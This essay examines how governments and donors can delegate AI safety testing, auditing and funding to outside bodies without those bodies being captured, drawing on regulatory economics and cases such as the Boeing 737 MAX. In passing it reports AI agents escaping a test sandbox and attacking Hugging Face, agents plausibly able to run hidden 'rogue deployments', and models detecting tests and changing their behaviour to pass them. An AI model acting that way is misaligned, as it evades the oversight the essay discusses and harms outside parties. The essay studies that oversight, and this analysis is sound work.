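# Delegating AI safety funding and oversight to local or third-party bodies without capture

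## What is delegated, and to what kinds of body

Delegation in AI safety means giving part of the work of keeping advanced AI safe to an organisation outside the companies that build it. These companies, the developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The outside organisation, called a delegated body, may test their models, inspect how they work, or distribute money for safety research. Governments and donors have delegated in this way for some years, and in 2026 several developers promised to let outsiders check them from within. The main worry is that an overseer may end up taking a company's side if it gets its income, recruits or information from that company. This worry is old and has little to do with AI.

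### The jobs

A donor or a ministry that wants safer AI often cannot tell good research from bad. It can pass its money to an intermediary fund, which decides what to pay for.

Checking the developers is a different job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used to build a model. An evaluation measures or describes a model or the organisation around it. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then tells others how far they can rely on them. The paper recommends that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It also recommends auditing the whole company.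 A model that never reaches a customer can still do damage from inside the company, and testing the model alone cannot show whether managers rush the safety team into signing off.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer follows a given set of rules, often ones the developer wrote itself. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the developer's precautions meet a standard of safety, regardless of what those rules require. A developer with weak rules can therefore pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment.

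Most of the work delegated so far is testing, done by people who usually call themselves evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that they give a model questions or staged situations and study what it does. Some tests measure a model's capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a more ambitious example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

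Such tests have limits even when independent bodies run them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much about a model outside the settings where it has been tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

Someone then has to decide what to do about a finding. A bad result might lead to a repair, a postponed release, a fine or the loss of a licence. At present the developer mostly makes that choice. In the cycle that Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR, testing and fixing continue until the company decides whether to release. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors carry out the examinations and public authorities enforce the results. Under either arrangement, an evaluator that finds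 something alarming cannot stop a release itself and can only hope that publication will shame the company or that a regulator will act.

### The bodies

Third-party auditors are outside organisations that check a developer's systems, practices or claims. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022; according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop the tests. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Apollo Research studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. Auditors need not be small specialists. Law firms, accountants and security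 testers could do parts of the work, and Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access to staff and systems.

Some governments run their own testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before developers release them. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* reports that it has about £66 million a year, while its American equivalent gets $10 million. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate incidents with rogue agents. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety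 problems that developers then fixed before release. As of December 2025, however, outside assessments were voluntary for developers.

A community board gives residents or local organisations a formal role in overseeing a technology or a site. In Oakland, California, for example, the Privacy Advisory Commission advises the city council on surveillance technology that city departments want to use. Members of such a board may know little about how the technology works, but they have a claim to a say because they live with the results.

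Intermediary funds seldom examine AI models themselves. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs gifts from entrepreneurs, justifies its AI safety grants by citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own. METR, an evaluator, lists the pooled funds of two similar organisations, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, among its supporters. Such funds therefore influence oversight, because they help to decide which evaluators can pay their staff.

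### Why anyone delegates

Companies sometimes set up outside inspection of their own industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜVs, inspection bodies whose successors now certify vehicles and medical devices. AI developers have similar motives, since a credible audit can reassure a hesitant customer or insurer and may help a company show in court that it took reasonable care.

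Governments also delegate for other reasons, and the most important is probably the shortage of expertise. Few people can examine a leading model competently, and many of them hold shares in the companies that make these models. A ministry on civil-service pay scales must compete for them with employers that can offer equity. Brundage and colleagues expect most governments to struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Private bodies struggle too. METR has had trouble finding enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The work is also harder because a developer may update a model often, and a conclusion about the old version can become misleading within days or weeks.

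An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can study what the public cannot see and report a conclusion. Companies already open their records to accountants and prospective buyers on similar terms. If developers had to publish everything for anyone to check, some details would help attackers, others would reveal trade secrets, and many would mean little to a lay reader.

Delegation is also a response to distrust of both developers and the state. Developers want to release products quickly, which puts pressure on their safety teams to approve them. Even without that pressure, colleagues who share a view of a project can miss its dangers. But a state that both makes the rules for AI and does all the checking would hold a great deal of power. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour private auditors under public supervision, with government setting minimum standards and punishing negligent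 audits.

The paper's case should be discounted somewhat because its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. All three organisations could expect more work if governments took the advice. The British institute is also evidence against any flat claim that states cannot do the job, since one government, with enough money, has built a testing service that developers use. It is much less clear whether governments with smaller budgets or less interest could copy it.

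### Principals, agents and capture

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The agent (here a person or an organisation, not an AI agent) has interests of its own and knows more about the work than the principal does. A householder who hires a builder is a principal, and so is a government that relies on an auditor's report about a model it cannot examine itself.

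An AI auditor tends to have several principals. According to Business Standard, METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". But the public has no contract with METR and cannot dismiss it. METR depends on donors to pay its researchers and on the developer being audited to give them access.

Capture is a persistent shift in an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's. It does not require a bribe, and a single lenient report does not prove it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, said that evaluators tell her they are careful about what they say because they want the companies to let them in again. An evaluator with that concern could bias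 a report by leaving things out, without writing anything false.

Independence is the protection against this, but the word covers several conditions, and a body can meet one while failing another:

- **Independence in law** concerns who can give the body orders, replace its leaders or close it. A nonprofit such as METR is free of the developers in this sense. A government institute is too, but it answers to ministers.
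- **Independence in money** concerns who pays, and whether an unwelcome finding could end the payments.
- **Independence in staff** concerns past employers, shares, friendships and hopes of a later job. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.
- **Independence in information** concerns whether the body can find things out for itself or sees only what the company shows it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complained about limits on whom assessors at OpenAI could talk to. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved beforehand.

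Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. These ties are not capture in the sense used here, because the evaluators inspect developers, not the movement. People who dislike the movement may still distrust these evaluators, and an auditor is of limited use if much of the public does not believe its findings.

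### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard. In September it emerged that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, and Anthropic's models also had security incidents during tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California later sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had followed him. On 29 September executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included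 work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. California passed a law on standards for independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a government licenses or designates.

### The size of the field

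The organisations expected to do this checking are few and small. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, in a multitrillion-dollar industry. METR, among the most prominent, had 20 employees in March 2024, and its website now lists about 25 technical staff, not counting management, operations and policy staff. Demand for evaluations is growing much faster than the field. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint call for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

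Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, auditing as they define it in full did not yet exist, and that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on the company's statements to ones that could rule out serious deception. The best existing work reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

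Two METR employees and one researcher from another nonprofit carried out the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, spending six days in all on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

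## How an overseer comes to serve the company it oversees

Capture happens when something repeatedly turns an overseer's decisions in the company's favour. Small auditors are at a disadvantage when they oversee very rich companies, but that alone doesn't mean they are captured. The classic economic explanation for capture is that companies get the regulation they want because they pay more for it than anyone else does.

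### Why an industry outbids the public

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Most people now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with him, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase.

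One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Hardly anyone would spend an evening studying oil policy to save $25, and even fewer would choose a congressman because of it. A refining company with millions at stake could pay people to work on the issue full time. He thought that an informed public would have rejected the quota in a direct vote. But voters choose representatives, who decide hundreds of questions at once, and most of those questions matter little to any one voter.

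If a politician refuses favours to ten industries, all ten will work to replace him, while the voters he protected gained only a little from each refusal and probably never heard of it. Industries can also pay him in ways that look respectable. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because every business needs lawyers, so a company can send work to a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

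In an industry of thousands of firms, each is tempted to let the others pay for lobbying. A few large firms can organise more easily, so Stigler supposed that a concentrated industry could put more money into a campaign, though he called this only a plausible conjecture. It fits AI rather well, since a handful of companies train the most capable models, while a dangerous model might harm nearly anybody.

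Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where roads were good, and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete well. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Good roads would also justify heavier trucks on public-interest grounds. When he tried to predict how early states would license eleven occupations, from barbers to vets, over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. Later economists loosened the theory, allowing that officials arbitrate between interests and do not always favour business.

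Stigler had little patience with reformers who lectured regulators about their duty. He wanted to change the regulators' political support and reward them for something other than serving the industry. He said much less about how a company rewards an overseer without the public noticing.

### The supervisor who keeps quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) supplied much of the missing mechanism. Jean Tirole, a French economist, added a supervisor between the usual principal and agent. The supervisor's only task is to find out what the principal cannot see. Tirole's examples include an owner, a head waiter and a waiter, and a bank, an auditor and a firm in the middle of a takeover. In AI oversight, the principal is the public, or a government on its behalf, the supervisor is the auditor, and the agent is the developer.

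Tirole imagines a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that a batch has arrived. A production engineer examines a sample and so has a fair idea how many parts are bad. If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can simply pay the engineer a flat salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the engineer's report.

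Private deals between the worker and the engineer spoil this arrangement. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so he will pay the engineer part of that money for a clean report. The engineer's salary is the same either way, so he accepts. The owner could tie the engineer's pay to the report, but whenever a clean report brings the two more in total than a bad one, the engineer can write the clean report and they can share the difference. In this extreme case the engineer is useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one.

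The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later sees evidence of the true quality, such as parts breaking in customers' hands, and can adjust the engineer's pay accordingly. This is harder with AI when the possible failure is rare. Users may complain within weeks if an auditor misses a common fault, but if it misses a small chance of disaster, years may pass without one, and nobody can tell from those years whether the audit was good.

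Firms seldom pay regulators in cash for their silence. Laffont and Tirole (1988) list other rewards in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. A firm can offer the prospect of a job, which may make an official more lenient years before any move. It can also befriend the agency's staff, avoid criticising the agency in public, or give money to politicians who have influence over the agency. An AI developer could similarly reward an evaluator by renewing its access to the developer's systems. Tirole adds that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, which he sees as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

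### When collusion does not pay

Jean-Jacques Laffont, another French economist, and Tirole then worked out how much a principal has to pay an overseer to report truthfully. In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly and relies on an agency for information. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one to keep extra profit. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low, which it can report or conceal but cannot forge. If it reports the proof, the firm loses the extra profit, so the firm has a stake in keeping the agency silent.

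Let Congress pay the agency s₁ for the proof and s₀ for a report of having found nothing, and call the firm's stake Φ. The firm will spend up to Φ on silence. Favours, however, are a wasteful way to pay people. They carry legal risk, and an official would usually prefer the price of the dinner to the dinner. So a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. Collusion does not pay if

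(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ.

The left side is what the firm would have to spend to compensate the agency for the reward it gives up by staying silent. The right side is what that silence is worth to the firm. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm and λ is 1, so the firm must spend two dollars to give the agency one dollar of benefit. Congress must then pay the agency at least $5 million more for the proof than for an empty report.

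Instead of paying a regulator so much to do its job, Congress can make Φ smaller. In the model, it does this by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs, which leaves a low-cost firm less to gain from pretending to have high costs. As a result, a high-cost firm makes less effort, produces less and charges more when Congress lacks information. The public bears these losses because a bribe is possible, even though none is paid in this solution.

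An AI regulator would face a similar trade-off. If one bad audit can keep a product worth billions off the market, the developer has a strong reason to suppress the audit. Letting the developer fix the fault and retake the test weakens that incentive and probably makes the auditor's job easier, but it also gives the developer less reason to build the model carefully from the start.

Laffont and Tirole stress in their 1991 version that an interest group has more power when it gains from keeping the principal ignorant. This undermines the common hope that rival lobbies will cancel each other out. In their model, residents who suffer from the firm's pollution can also gain from the agency's silence, because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. The residents' pressure on the agency then adds to the firm's. A government department that wants its country's AI companies to succeed could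 likewise join a developer in preferring an audit that finds nothing.

The principal's task is harder than it looks in Laffont and Tirole's model. They assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they admit is a simplification. They also assume that the agency either has proof or has none. An AI auditor more often has a judgement, such as that a safeguard would probably fail against a skilled attacker, and the auditor can weaken "probably" to "possibly" without hiding a document.

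An overseer can also serve the company by agreeing not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport a finding from a deal made earlier, in which the supervisor takes a payment and stops monitoring. It finds that the principal can ignore the earlier kind of deal if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Audits of frontier developers are slow, expensive and often inconclusive, so the principal can't ignore it there. For example, an auditor that agrees not to test the models a company uses internally will have no findings about them to conceal.

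### The auditor's choice in figures

The auditor's own calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose it finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the developer drops it with probability r and it loses future profit of V. If it hides the fault, somebody exposes it with probability p and it loses L, in fines, lawsuits and departing clients. An auditor that cares only about money will report if

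pL > rV.

In a hypothetical case where V is $10 million, r is 0.5 and p is 0.05, reporting the fault costs the auditor $5 million on average. Hiding it costs one twentieth of L on average, so reporting is cheaper only if L is greater than $100 million.

| Assumed case (V = $10 million throughout) | r | p | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can easily drop the auditor | 0.5 | 0.05 | $100 million |
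| Same, but exposure is five times as likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | $20 million |
| Developer can rarely drop the auditor | 0.05 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Developer cannot drop the auditor | 0 | 0.05 | zero |
| Developer cannot drop the auditor but rewards silence with $3 million of other work | 0 | 0.05 | $60 million |

Most AI auditors do not have $100 million to lose. If losing $10 million would bankrupt an auditor, a larger fine would not deter it any further. With the other figures as in the first row, the chance of exposure would then have to exceed one half before reporting made financial sense. Very large penalties therefore deter a big accounting firm more than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff.

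Taking away the developer's power to dismiss the auditor does far more in this example than any plausible fine. With r at zero, even a small expected penalty tips the balance towards reporting. But r has to be zero in fact as well as in the contract. A developer that cannot end this year's audit may still choose somebody else next year, and other developers may avoid an auditor known to be strict. The last row shows a further gap, since a company that has lost the power to punish may still be able to reward. (The row assumes that the auditor keeps the $3 million even if it is caught.)

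Many people who test AI models took up the work because they fear what the models might do, and some of them would report a fault even at a heavy loss to themselves. But developers who choose their own auditors can avoid hiring them. Lenient firms then win more work than strict ones, and the average audit becomes more lenient without anybody changing their mind. V can represent lost access as well as money.

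### Capture without payment

Everyone in these models knows the truth about the fault, except the principal. In practice the overseer may believe its own clean report.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) looked for both kinds of influence in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, the researchers conducted 17 interviews with specialists, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and staff of a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of channels through which industries influence policy, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most in AI.

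| Channel | Interviews, of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies offer their own safety policies as the starting point for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering uses |
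| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and co-host events with news outlets |

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four. Lobbying and research grants also cost money, but the specialists worried most about influence over what officials know and which questions they think are worth asking.

An overseer that depends on a company for information may receive it late, incomplete or not at all. One interviewee complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other companies still released such data. Other interviewees feared that companies would answer official questions slowly or incompletely. Even an auditor with closer access has this problem, because it cannot ask for a record it does not know exists.

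The problem would remain even with full access. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The company has more figures than the outsider and can always produce another. Even when the company answers honestly, the outsider ends up discussing the matter in the company's terms.

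Agenda-setting happens even earlier, before an overseer has examined anything. Interviewees named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a voluntary document that could shape later regulation. Wei and colleagues say such documents are often useful. But a compliance audit based on one won't cover any danger the document leaves out.

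### Shared outlook and status

Writing about finance in 2013, the legal scholar James Kwak described another form of influence, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to favour an industry through group identity, relationship networks and status. They might see themselves as the same sort of people as the bankers, know them socially, or look up to them. Such a regulator sincerely thinks the industry's arguments are good, and if he has heard few others, he may have no way to notice what is wrong with them.

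How much of this exists in AI is uncertain. None of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulators identified with AI companies as Kwak says they did with banks. They worried more about the influence of status. One described politicians who want to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date, and claim that the engineers who build AI are not afraid of it because they understand it. Officials who accept that only builders understand AI are likely to discount an independent auditor's evidence before seeing it.

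The evidence about auditors themselves is very thin. One policy analyst told the researchers that auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry, and had the impression that "a bit of indirect influence" was happening. Stronger influence is possible because the field is small and people move around in it. Shared fears might matter as much as social ties. An auditor and a developer's safety team who both worry mainly about rogue AI could sincerely agree to spend little time on fraud or discrimination.

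Penalties do little against cultural capture. In the inequality above, an auditor weighs the cost of reporting a fault it has found. An auditor that has convinced itself there is no fault never makes that calculation, so raising L from $10 million to $100 million will not change its mind. Fining careless work as well as concealment might make it look harder, but a shared blind spot can survive careful work. Many of the interviewees thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless. Wei and colleagues gathered modest suggestions: recruiting people from different backgrounds, changing agencies' culture, and teaching officials that the danger exists.

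### How much the interviews can show

It is easy to read too much into the study's counts. The researchers found interviewees through searches, lists of experts and their own contacts, so the 17 interviews are not a random sample. Showing people a list of channels may also have prompted them to mention some they would otherwise have left out. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting show that specialists thought it important, but not how often companies tried it or whether it worked.

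The interviews also predate California's law on independent verification organisations and developers' promises to admit embedded evaluators. General-purpose AI rules were not yet being enforced in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so hardly anyone could speak from experience about lenient enforcement. The study is mainly about legislators and officials, and its short passage on private auditors draws partly on other people's research.

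Its most useful finding may be that most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Stigler expected industries to ask for regulation that keeps competitors out, and many commentators on AI still mean this when they say "capture". Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of those, an economist, thought legal barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, since this would cost them little and force rivals to catch up. An auditing regime could go wrong in the same way if it adopted a standard that the largest developers already meet and that nobody has shown to be sufficient.

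### When influence is only expertise

Companies take part in regulation for good reasons as well as bad ones, and regulators often need them to, because the people who built a system usually know best where it is likely to fail. An auditor that refused to speak to a developer's engineers would be independent but would miss a great deal. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation unavoidable and desirable, especially where it gives officials technical knowledge. Their interviewees also acknowledged that some companies sincerely want the public to be protected.

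For this reason they count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and does so because industry influenced the people who made it. A foolish rule that no company asked for is not capture, nor is a sensible rule that companies lobbied for. Both conditions are hard to establish. The researchers' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but people who agree on that goal can still disagree about how much innovation to give up for it, and each may then regard the other's preferred rule as capture.

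Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. The researchers warn against declaring capture while the debate continues. They suspect that some companies make the accusation because it suits them, and they cite a study of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing trade in which claims of capture helped justify deregulation. A developer that dislikes a strict auditor could likewise claim that the auditor works for its competitors.

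Technology companies have helped pay for technical advisers in Congress, and the case is hard to judge. A company may do this because badly drafted rules are bad for business. The former staffer thought that having more technical experts in these offices sometimes made "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. The experts may have absorbed the industry's view of what was reasonable, or they may have seen that the proposals would not work. Knowing who paid their salaries is a reason to check, but to settle the matter, somebody would have to examine the abandoned proposals and judge whether the public would have been better off with them.

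## Which powers to delegate and which to keep

A government that wants outside help with AI safety can delegate five powers. From weakest to strongest, they are advising, testing models, auditing whether a developer follows its rules, judging whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and blocking a release and punishing the company. Capture does more harm when the delegated power is stronger, mainly because bad decisions become harder for others to notice and reverse.

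A captured adviser does limited harm if officials also listen to other people. A captured tester can leave an alarming result out of its report, but a second team with the same access can repeat the test. Similarly, a false compliance audit may mislead customers, insurers and courts for a while, but another auditor can still compare the company's rules with its records.

Adequacy assessments are much harder to check. Two honest experts can study the same safeguard and disagree about whether it is good enough, so a captured assessor's leniency looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Officials who lack expertise are also unlikely to look further once a qualified body has told them a developer is safe.

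If the only body with the power to block a release is captured, it could let a dangerous model reach the public, and nobody else could lawfully stop the release. It could also block a competitor's safe model. Developers would have the most to gain from influencing a body with this power.

This suggests delegating tests and compliance audits fairly freely and keeping vetoes and fines with government. Judging adequacy is the hardest power to assign, because mistakes are harmful and difficult to detect, but governments also need the most help with it.

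### The case for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments create "regulatory markets". The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, and the government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed.

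The attraction is that elected officials would still decide how much risk the public should bear, while people who understand the models would decide how to measure and reduce it. A private regulator could rewrite a test in a week and pay its engineers properly. It would also have a commercial reason to invent better tests, because developers would prefer a regulator that achieved the required safety with less delay. If one regulator began doing its job badly, the government could close it and send its clients to another, which it could hardly do with a ministry.

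Dean Ball, a policy writer who has also worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part, who in return would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom's model of independent verification organisations (IVOs) is similar. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, has argued that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

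A voluntary scheme needs a reward like this, or few developers would join. But protection from lawsuits removes another check on the developer. If a captured IVO certifies an unsafe model, the certificate may also weaken the claims for damages of the people the model harms.

### The credit-rating objection

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares IVOs to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If an employee at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs, but certification didn't solve the problem. An agency that refused to give the top rating lost the business immediately, while the penalties for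 bad ratings came years later and never threatened any agency's survival.

Scholl expects AI auditors to behave the same way, enforcing only the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and price. He has little faith in punishment after the fact, and notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Customers might not correct the problem either. A building's buyer wants the fire code enforced because he could be hurt in a fire, but a company buying an AI model may see light oversight as a sign that the developer focused on features. Much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people other than the buyer.

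He also thinks that officials could stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor by assigning auditors at random, but that this obvious fix would remove one of the main reasons for having a market. Auditors would no longer compete to invent better tests, because better tests would not win them clients.

Supporters of IVOs have a partial answer to this, which is that auditors could compete for the government's approval instead of the developers'. For instance, officials could give more assignments to auditors whose earlier findings held up. That would keep some reward for good work, but officials would have to be able to recognise it.

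A race to the minimum is also harmless if the minimum is high enough. A builder's inspector can enforce only the building code and still keep people safe, because the code was written after many fires. Hadfield and Clark leave government to set the minimum, so their scheme depends on how well government can define and measure the outcomes it wants. That seems feasible for self-driving cars, which drive enough miles to produce meaningful accident rates. But government can't observe a comparable rate for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a private regulator could meet every measurable target while the danger grew. Scholl's objection is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risks than for common faults.

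He is less convincing on insulation from politics. He correctly points out that being safe has not protected vaccines from political attack, but a public regulator would be at least as exposed to such attacks.

### An industry body under federal supervision

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. The board described in his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The AI industry would probably provide most of the money. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models counted as "frontier", and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for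 dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If matters became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

This body would start near the bottom of the ladder and climb to the top, and its safeguards would have to grow with its powers. Hassabis says developers would help write the early tests, but the body should later build its own secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass them. He does not explain how the body would resist pressure from the companies that paid for it. A slowdown agreed among the leading developers could also benefit them commercially, particularly if it stopped smaller competitors from catching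 up.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and his AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom such a body would oversee, endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Stigler would have found their support suspicious, though companies that fear a careless rival will cause a disaster have honest reasons to want rules. Hassabis told reporters that he hoped to see the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

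Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. The FAA is also the best-known case of a regulator that kept its veto but delegated almost everything it needed to use that veto well, though the comparison is usually meant as praise for aviation safety.

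### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated a much older airliner with larger engines set further forward on the wing. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any action from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

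On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots could not overcome it, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Most of the world's regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March, and American airlines could not carry passengers on it again until late 2020.

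The FAA has always relied on people in the industry to help it certify aircraft, because it could never employ enough engineers to inspect every part. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to the agency. Under a newer scheme, which covered Boeing from 2009, the company chose and managed these representatives itself. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, around 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's certification unit, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff.

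The FAA could decide how much of each project to delegate. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the transport department's inspector general. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots would need did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

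The House transport committee's final report (2020), written by its Democratic majority, found that Boeing's representatives had often failed to pass on what they knew. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. At least four of the representatives knew about the test, but none of them reported it to the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

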